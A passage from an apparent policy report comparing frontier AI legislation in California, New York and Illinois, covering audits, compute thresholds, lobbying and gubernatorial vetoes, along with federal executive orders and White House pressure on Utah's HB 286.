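Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a duty with no equivalent in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. It can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure,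 describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit has two weaknesses. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework and has no duty to judge whether the framework is good enough. The state also sees less than the auditor, because the act gives the Attorney General and the emergency management agency access to the report with the company's redactions. A separate clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain them some other way.

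CSIS discusses the Illinois audit alongside third-party evaluation, but the two serve different purposes. An evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get instructions for a weapon out of it, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. A company could pass an audit with a dangerous model if its framework was lax, or fail with a safe model because it skipped a step. The effect of removing a "third-party" clause from a bill therefore depends on which kind of check the clause required.

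CSIS attributes the loss of audits in California and New York partly to industry opposition. This is plausible, but the drafts alone don't show who caused a change. A California Legislature analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the groups that sponsored the bill, but legislative records much less often identify who asked for a deletion.

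### From "a description" to "a high-level summary"

California's training-data law, AB 2013, is better documented. Shen and colleagues traced it from its introduction in January 2024, using the committee reports from each stage. Early revisions extended the required disclosures to personal information, changes to datasets and dataset statistics. The Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without this information and called the requirements modest.

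Companies and trade groups objected that the bill was technically impractical, used vague definitions and threatened trade secrets. Committee amendments then narrowed the definition of AI and changed the central duty from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Opponents then argued that disclosure would harm competition. The Senate version added exemptions, including one for systems that operate aircraft, and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. After more objections, senators limited the bill to generative AI and to a system's original developer, even if someone else had modified the system.

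The wording matters because an accurate summary can still be too vague to be useful. Suppose a writer wants to know whether a company trained a model on her novels. She might find out from a description of each dataset, but not from a statement that the company used "publicly available text". Shen and colleagues also found no enforcement provisions in the final law, whereas under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek a penalty for missing or misleading documents.

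The AB 2013 record also gives better evidence of why the bill changed than the RAISE and SB 53 drafts do for theirs. Each major amendment followed written objections to the provision it changed. We cannot tell which objector mattered most, or whether legislators agreed with the objections or only wanted to keep the bill from failing. But the sequence makes it likely that industry pressure played some part in the narrowing.

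### Company promises and European rules

The surviving state duties go somewhat beyond what companies had proposed. CSIS found the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's framework the lightest of the nine documents. The Seoul commitments have no whistleblower protections, and Anthropic's framework has no measures for securing a model, an omission CSIS found surprising. SB 53 covers both and adds a statutory deadline for reporting incidents.

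The Seoul signatories did, though, pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, which none of the three state laws requires. The deployment ban that New York dropped from RAISE would have made a similar duty binding. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic restricting its Mythos model, which no authority could have compelled. SB 53 changes this only slightly. A company could be penalized for releasing a model that its published framework commits it to withhold, but it could also rewrite the framework. Companies seem more willing to accept limits that they can interpret themselves.

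The European rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than the American ones. The AI Act places basic duties on models trained with at least 10^23 operations and its heaviest duties on those trained with at least 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The Code of Practice covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It calls for outside evaluation of models unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Its deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. CSIS says companies have longer to report under the European rules than under most American bills,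 but the European deadline for infrastructure is shorter than California's usual 15 days.

One explanation for the overlap is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how European rules spread abroad because companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. CSIS prefers the explanation that American and European texts developed in parallel, with many of the same people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both California's expert report and the Code's transparency section. The same few companies commented on nearly all of these texts. Biden's 2023 order also came before the final AI Act, and European negotiators used its compute threshold as a benchmark.

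CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown power or duties on computing providers, so these parts of SB 1047 could hardly have come from Europe. The states also did not adopt Europe's lower compute threshold or its wider list of harms. But Bengio and Bommasani could have carried ideas from Europe as easily as from the United States. The AI Act was also law before any of these state bills passed. Companies already preparing for it would have been able to meet a similar duty in California at little extra cost, so the Act may have reduced their resistance even if no American legislator copied its rules.

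The wording suggests a more direct influence, with states copying from one another. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's almost word for word, including its exceptions for publicly available information and lawful federal activity. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which RAISE and the Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards the benchmark it set. Illinois started from the same template but added an audit requirement, which it protected from weaker federal rules. A developer may satisfy the Illinois act by following a federal law instead, but only if state officials designate that law and it requires audits at least broadly as strict as the state's own.

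## State bills compared: California, New York and Illinois

California's two frontier AI bills come closest to a controlled comparison. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Democratic majorities passed them a year apart. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53 in September 2025. Factors that stayed the same over that year, such as the governor's party or the state's reliance on technology companies, cannot by themselves explain the different outcomes. New York and Illinois allow a rough test of the explanations drawn from California.

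### SB 1047 and its opponents

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents.

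Opponents of SB 1047 focused on liability. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, along with trade groups, warned that the bill would stifle small companies. Opponents also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to prison if someone misused their products. In June 2024 the Assembly committee tried to calm some of these fears by pointing out that the bill covered only models with more than $100 million of training compute, created no licensing scheme, and required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. The committee added that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Anthropic later said much the same about SB 53, so closeness to industry practice can't fully explain why only one of the bills became law.

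SB 1047 had comfortable majorities in both houses of the legislature. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and the Assembly by 48 to 16 in August. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. Opposition had grown over the summer, and the Assembly vote fell short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

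Wiener made large concessions as the bill advanced. It went through ten sets of amendments, and the August ones were meant to win over developers. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had written to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks in July, signalling that it could support an amended bill. Wiener then revised the text, partly on Anthropic's advice. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) says the revision removed a government oversight body. This was probably the Frontier Model Division, which would have worked under the Board of Frontier Models, since the bill that Newsom received still created the board.

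Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to a news report carried by techyes. OpenAI opposed the bill. A Meta representative called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Duties to prevent misuse would have been especially awkward for Meta because it had released its Llama 3 model openly that April, and people had already downloaded it 20 million times.

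Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047 within weeks, after Wiener changed the bill, while the governor and federal policy stayed the same. A bill's content evidently affects whether a developer will support it, though one developer's cautious support was not enough to save SB 1047.

### Did the compute threshold sink the bill?

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He thought any law had to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

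He did not accept all of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's threshold does not fit with his signing SB 53, which kept the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignores how people use a model. SB 53 added a revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model but few sales has lighter duties than it would have had under SB 1047. If the threshold had been decisive, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

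A more charitable reading is that Newsom's complaint about the threshold was partly about how heavy the duties were. A crude threshold does less damage when it triggers light duties. A developer that SB 1047 covered by mistake would have faced audits, a shutdown duty and possible liability, whereas SB 53 mostly requires it to publish documents and report incidents. This reading does not address his concern about a "false sense of security", which a disclosure law could create just as easily.

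Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed the criticism while legislators could still change the text. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that the bill's safeguards mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That description nearly fits SB 53, but it understates the parts of SB 1047 that companies feared most.

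### The California Report

After the veto, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, prepared a report on frontier AI at Newsom's request. Li had opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version on June 17. The report did not endorse or oppose any bill.

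*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) began with a dilemma from an international expert review led by Bengio. Legislators who regulate before they have good evidence may pass useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for the evidence, they may act too late. The report proposed passing rules that produce evidence.

The argument for transparency rules is that developers know far more about their models than officials or outside researchers do. If developers must publish how they assess and reduce risks, officials can judge whether those measures are adequate and whether a stronger rule is necessary. Incident reports add information about harms that nobody thought to list in a statute. Officials can then write narrower duties, revise thresholds that turn out to be wrong, and concentrate enforcement on the developers that need it.

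Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index to show how much information was missing. It scored 14 large developers on disclosure, and the average was 47 per cent for risks, 31 per cent for measures to reduce them, and 15 per cent for the effects of models after release. In their report, they also drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies that had withheld damaging research, though they did not claim that AI companies had the same motives.

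The report recommended combining disclosure with outside verification, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Developers do not fully understand their own models, so publishing what they know leaves gaps. Outside assessors could fill some of these gaps because they are more numerous and varied than company staff and do not depend on the company for their income. Companies' terms of service could expose these assessors to bans or lawsuits, so the report recommended legal protection for them. It also acknowledged the worry that disclosure might substitute for real change, and suggested that officials plan how they would use the information.

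SB 53 followed these recommendations unevenly.

| Subject | California Report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should publish them | Developers must publish them |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from the public |
| Outside checks | Third-party assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Developers must say how far they used outside assessors |
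| Whistleblowers | Consider covering risks that break no law, and weigh covering contractors | Covers some risks that break no law, but not contractors |
| Scope | Don't use compute alone; be wary of company size; keep thresholds easy to change | Compute plus revenue; only the legislature can change them |

Wiener took most of the reporting scheme, but the verification largely disappeared. None of the report's eight principles includes a shutdown duty or a ban on releasing risky models, which were among the most burdensome parts of SB 1047. Transformer therefore overstated the similarity when it said the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from liability, which the report barely discussed.

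The report also answered Newsom's demand for evidence, and the evidence had become more worrying. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Yet Wiener's 2025 bill was not stricter than his 2024 bill, so the evidence of danger alone does not explain how strict the bills were.

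### SB 53 and the September cuts

All but one of SB 1047's sponsors also sponsored SB 53, as did the Secure AI Project. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists more than 50 supporting organisations, including unions, children's groups, the University of California and Anthropic. Five business groups opposed the bill. Four more opposed it unless Wiener amended it, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had both opposed SB 1047 outright. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes to the bill.

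Those changes were substantial. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but on an early version, before Wiener rewrote the bill around safety plans in July. On September 5 he narrowed it again:

- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
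- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Companies could send risk assessments of models they used internally to the state in confidence, with no duty to publish them.

The committee wrote that these and other cuts addressed "opposition concerns". This is better evidence of industry influence than the drafts alone, although it does not show which group obtained which cut. The most telling loss is the audit clause, which was cut even though it would not have taken effect for more than four years and the expert-written California Report had supported independent checks.

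The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet still wanted changes. In a joint letter, they said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries companies would send to the state, and they saw no need for a whistleblower law covering only one industry.

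The trade groups also objected to the exemption for smaller developers, quoting the California Report's warning that a company such as DeepSeek could build a risky model without being large. George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts this objection, because a rule that exempts newcomers doesn't keep them out. But support for the theory is mixed here. Anthropic, which would bear the full duties, praised the exemption, and the trade groups may also have objected because they expected a bill covering more companies to attract more opponents.

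Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that without a law, developers might feel pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. It contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom in August to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The bill partly met this request by letting state officials accept compliance with federal rules, but only if those rules are at least as strict as California's.

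By early September, even some critics of SB 1047 expected Newsom to sign SB 53. Dean Ball, who had recently left his post as a White House AI adviser, put the chance at about 75 per cent. Newsom signed the bill later that month and presented it as a balance between protecting the public and letting the industry grow.

### Why two bills cannot settle the question

At least four things changed between the veto and the signature.

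- The duties became much lighter. SB 53 had no liability for harm, shutdown duty, compulsory audit or ban on risky releases.
- Newsom had expert cover. He could sign a bill based on a report that he had commissioned himself, from a group whose leaders included a prominent opponent of SB 1047.
- Developers' resistance weakened. Anthropic moved from cautious approval to full support, and OpenAI asked for an exemption where it had previously opposed the bill.
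- The federal setting changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance, and Biden's executive order was still in force. By September 2025 Trump had rescinded the order, and the Senate had refused to freeze state AI laws.

All four changes made a signature more likely, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. The lighter duties might have been enough without the report, or Newsom might have signed a heavier bill in 2025 because he no longer expected the federal government to act. The changes also affected one another. The report gave Wiener a model for a lighter bill, which was easier for companies to accept. Because such causes tend to occur together, they would be hard to separate even with more cases.

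Newsom's need for money from the technology industry looks like a weaker explanation. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said before SB 53 reached the governor that he needed that money. Steyer may well be right, but Newsom presumably needed it in 2024 too. A constant need could explain why he would sign only a light bill, but not why he signed one at all.

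Public attention is harder to assess. SB 1047 drew in Nobel laureates and Hollywood actors, while the companies that disliked SB 53 mostly complained in Wiener's office, according to Transformer. Pepper Culpepper's theory predicts that business would do worse in the more public fight, yet the industry got its veto of SB 1047. The theory concerns issues that voters care about, however, and celebrity endorsements don't prove that many voters were following the bill.

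### New York: bargaining after the vote

Newsom could only accept or reject SB 1047 once it reached his desk, but Governor Kathy Hochul could still negotiate changes to the RAISE Act. She had obtained changes to roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her, more than any previous governor, according to MultiState (2025).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would have died if Governor Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year. Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, needed her signature, so she could get her way on the ban and the thresholds by waiting.

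Hochul's opening proposal replaced the bill with text almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, legislators refused it, and the talks seemed to stall. The two sides eventually agreed to keep the Californian text as a base and strengthen parts of it. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including those they only reasonably believed had happened, and their plans would have to describe "in detail" how they handled risks. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) adds that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, would write rules and enforce the law.

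The sponsors lost the ban on unreasonably risky releases. They also lost a threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered developers with high investment but little revenue, including some in China. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, and by April 2026 the legislature had made the promised changes through a separate bill, S.8828, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as an overhaul. No formal rule required legislators to pass the changes, but New York legislatures have always honored such agreements.

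Both sides claimed success. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards more consistent rules. Gounardes and Bores had reason to talk up the deal because they had lost their main provision, but they did get more than Hochul first offered.

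The outcome fits George Tsebelis's account of veto players well, since the final text was close to what the reluctant governor would accept. It also shows how a less demanding law in one state can weaken a bill in another. SB 53 had been law for less than three months when Hochul signed, and it allowed her to ask for consistency between states instead of having to find her own alternative or defend an outright veto.

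New York therefore arrived at a law much like California's in less time and with fewer steps. Newsom vetoed Wiener's strict bill, and a lighter one followed a year later, after an expert report. Gounardes and Bores went from a strict bill to a deal on a light law in six months, without an expert commission of their own. If Newsom had been able to renegotiate SB 1047 in September 2024, something like SB 53 might have become law that year, though he would have had no Californian precedent to copy.

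It is less clear when New York dropped compulsory audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that legislators passed an audit requirement and then lost it in negotiations that industry heavily influenced. City & State New York did not list audits among the sponsors' main concessions to Governor Hochul. Legislators may have removed the requirement before the June vote, in which case Hochul was not responsible for its loss.

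Hochul signed the act in the same month that Trump issued his order against state AI laws, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes the close timing. The order did not deter her, and she publicly contrasted her action with the federal government's indifference. But it may have made matching California's text more attractive, because two large states with the same rules are harder to dismiss as a patchwork.

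### Illinois: an audit becomes law

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, with its annual audit requirement intact. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that the House approved it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Most Republican legislators in Illinois voted for the bill even though, as Skadden points out, the White House opposed such state laws.

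Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315. In April, before Mary Edly-Allen added the frontier text to the bill, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the company still preferred federal rules. But she said Illinois, California and New York could help develop "aligned frameworks" that could set a national direction. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by other means. By 2026 two large states had frontier laws and Congress had passed none, so similar state laws may have looked like the best available way to get a single standard. Lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

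Unlike the two developers, TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or national safety standards. TechNet's Ninia Linero told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the audits would not start until 2028, leaving time to develop methods, and that auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework.

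Those are fair answers to the trade groups, but they don't explain why the audit clause survived in Illinois. California legislators removed the audits from SB 53, even though those would have started two years later than Illinois's and would also have checked whether developers kept their promises. The delay and modest scope of the Illinois audit may have helped, but something else must have differed.

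One possible explanation is the developers' position. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, so only OpenAI's support was new. OpenAI may have given up little by offering it. Several companies publish frameworks full of statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and an auditor could hardly find that a company had breached them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that passing the audit would not prove a model safe, and wanted outside evaluation of the risks themselves to come next.

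Timing may also have helped. Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, said the dangers were no longer theoretical, citing an AI-inspired mass shooting, an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and Anthropic's decision that April to withhold its Mythos model. Bommasani and colleagues had noted a year earlier that Illinois legislators were already considering annual third-party audits. The proposal existed before the events that made it seem urgent, as John Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect. We can't tell whether legislators would have passed it without those events.

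Illinois's economy also differs from California's. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Pritzker had fewer developers to lose, and he attacked Congress for being "captive to special interests" that profited from the lack of regulation. But most of the large developers are outside New York too, and Hochul still insisted on a lighter law.

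### The four bills side by side

| Condition | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duty when passed | Liability, with a shutdown duty | Publish and report | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Annual audit |
| Legislature | Passed easily | Passed | Passed | Passed almost unanimously |
| Trade groups | Opposed | Opposed or wanted changes | Welcomed the final deal (Tech:NYC) | Opposed |
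| Developers | Anthropic cautiously in favour; OpenAI opposed; Meta critical | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted an exemption | Technology lobbyists opposed the original bill | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |
| State law to copy | None | None | California's | California's and New York's |
| White House | Had its own safety order | Favoured light regulation | Had just issued an order against state laws | Opposed state laws |
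| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed December 2025 after a deal to rewrite it; rewrite enacted by April 2026 | Signed with audits, July 2026 |

All four bills passed the legislature, and the governors decided what became law. Trade-group opposition explains little of the difference in outcomes, since the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315, and only SB 1047 failed. A local expert report may have helped Newsom to sign SB 53. New York and Illinois passed their laws without such a report, although they borrowed heavily from the Californian text that came out of it.

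Federal opposition did not stop the New York or Illinois bills. It may matter more in a state such as Utah, where a Republican legislature is more likely to heed a letter from a Republican White House. All three states in the table have Democratic governors and legislatures, so they can't show how the same bills would fare elsewhere.

Illinois also shows that states can pass more than transparency rules. Still, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as amended, contain no new liability for harm, shutdown duty or ban on risky releases. SB 1047 contained all three, so its veto does not show which of them was unacceptable. RAISE is slightly more informative, because it had a ban but no shutdown duty, and Hochul insisted on removing the ban. But she replaced the whole bill, and may have objected to more than the ban.

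James Q. Wilson's work suggests that a state with a disclosure law should find it easier to add audits later. Yet Illinois, the first state to require annual audits, had no frontier law before then. California and New York already had disclosure laws but had not added compulsory audits. Their laws were only a few months old, so it is too early to say that the two states have stalled. But Pritzker was choosing between an audit law and no law, while Newsom and Hochul already had the lighter laws they had asked for.

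## Presidential orders, letters to states and lawsuits

Governors decided which frontier bills became law in California, New York and Illinois. A president can't veto a state bill or repeal a state law, but Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both influenced state AI legislation. Biden did so through a definition that legislators copied, and Trump through lawsuits, threats to funding and a one-sentence memo.

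### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It reaches companies and states only through powers that Congress has granted, such as control over exports or some discretion over grants. A president can also ask people to do things that no law requires, and people often agree to do them.

| Tool | Example in AI policy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Define a term | The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order | Binds federal agencies; others may copy it or not |
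| Use a power from Congress | Compulsory reports from developers; export controls | Reaches only as far as the statute behind it |
| Put conditions on grants | Broadband money in Trump's December 2025 order | The law that created the grant may not allow the condition |
| Sue | The case against Colorado | A judge decides |
| Persuade | The Utah memo; the September 2026 accord | No legal force |

Orders are quick to issue because no legislature has to vote, but the next president can revoke them just as quickly.

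### Biden's order and the threshold that outlived it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, very large models. The reports had to cover the training, the security of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the department defined which models were covered, the requirement applied to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

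Biden's order required companies to report to the government, but not to publish anything or meet a safety standard. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the use of this law for routine testing and reporting.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That ended the federal reporting duty, but state legislators in both parties kept using the threshold, which appears in California law.

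We can be fairly confident that the state bills took the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, because so many legislators are unlikely to have chosen it independently. But they may not have wanted to continue his policy. Using a number that companies already knew also avoided an argument about where to set the threshold.

### The administration's case for one standard

The Trump administration first set out its objections to state AI laws in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. CSIS highlights the plan's recommendations that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state rules interfere with its work.

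Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, gave agencies specific tasks, most of them with deadlines. The text in the Federal Register (2025) assigns the following:

- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws.
- **A list.** The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws.
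- **Broadband money.** States with a law on the list would lose access to part of the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, namely the money for purposes other than building networks.
- **Other grants.** Agencies had to consider making grants depend on a state not passing a conflicting law, or agreeing not to enforce one while it received the money.
- **A federal disclosure standard.** The FCC had to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
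- **Deception.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The FCC's task is the most relevant to frontier laws, because California and New York mainly require reporting and disclosure. The Commerce Secretary also had to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information. Transparency rules therefore raise a constitutional question, even though they are easier for companies to meet than audits or bans.

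The administration gives three reasons for a single standard. It says that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the result an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". It also says that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws can regulate business beyond the state's borders, which the Constitution sometimes forbids.

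The first reason is partly valid, because even similar laws can differ in detail, as California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents do. But the point about start-ups applies poorly to frontier laws, since most exempt small firms from their main duties. The complaint about bias relates to discrimination laws such as Colorado's, not to a duty to publish a plan for preventing cyberattacks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supports a federal framework but wants it to distinguish child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

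### Why an order cannot override a state law

Order 14365 does not itself cancel any state law. It limits the broadband condition to what federal law allows and directs the White House's science and AI advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. Under the order, that proposal may not call for overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

The resulting framework, published on March 20, 2026, recommended that Congress set a light national standard that would preempt existing and future state laws. It had no legal force. The privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast.

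The FTC's statement was due in March under the order, but the commission's two members did not vote until July 1, when they agreed to seek comments on a proposal. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law can override it even if Congress never said so. For instance, if a state law forced a company to make its model give false answers, the company could not obey it without deceiving customers, which federal law forbids.

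The theory is weak where it claims that a state law requires false answers. A court would have to decide that, and EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory is right, it would hardly affect a law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, because publishing a framework doesn't change what a model tells its users. The proposal also came too late for its main target, the Colorado law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the proposal specifically mentioned that law, which the state had already repealed.

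### Utah's transparency bill

Utah is the clearest example of White House pressure on a frontier bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in technology sales at Google, wrote HB 286 as a transparency rule. He told a committee that it would not "micromanage" algorithms and only asked companies how they would keep people safe, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). But its penalties were higher than California's. A summary from the Better Utah Institute puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Employees who suffered retaliation for raising concerns could have sued for double back pay.

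A committee voted 8 to 0 for the bill on January 27 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5 it reached the House floor, where the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which in Utah means putting a bill on hold without a vote.

A week later the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent its memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the state Senate majority leader. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and gives no legal reason. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. The officials offered no amendments that would satisfy them, according to a person familiar with the conversations.

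The bill never came off hold. House leaders sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3, and the House struck its enacting clause on March 6, according to the legislative history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*. This history shows that the bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast says that it died in the Senate.

The dates also don't fully fit the usual account of how the bill died. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before Snider's motion, but it came a week after, so it can't have caused the hold. The earlier conversations might have caused it, since they began around the start of February. But the evidence for them comes from an anonymous source, and we don't know whether Snider had heard about them.

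There is better evidence that White House opposition kept the bill on hold. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the federal government's concerns and that legislators would keep studying HB 286. He promised a separate bill on companion chatbots would "for sure" move forward. So House leaders were willing to regulate AI that year, but not to pass the bill the White House had singled out. Schultz may have had his own doubts about the bill, in which case the memo gave him a convenient reason to stop it.

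Other Utah Republicans were less accommodating. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Governor Spencer Cox said regulation "should be left to the states". The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them when asked. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers then told Trump in a letter, quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), that they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing states to abandon such legislation.

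HB 286 also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots, and Order 14365 had listed child safety among the subjects to leave to the states. But that exception applied only to the administration's proposal to Congress, so it did not stop officials from opposing a state bill.

Despite the dispute, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 in a Republican primary on June 23, and he won the seat that November. Many things affect a primary, including the incumbent's record, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted the bill. It does suggest that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win office, which other legislators may notice in 2027.

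### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems that businesses use for decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and insurance, and required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Although it was not a frontier law, it was the only state law that Order 14365 named and the first AI law that the Justice Department challenged by joining a lawsuit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
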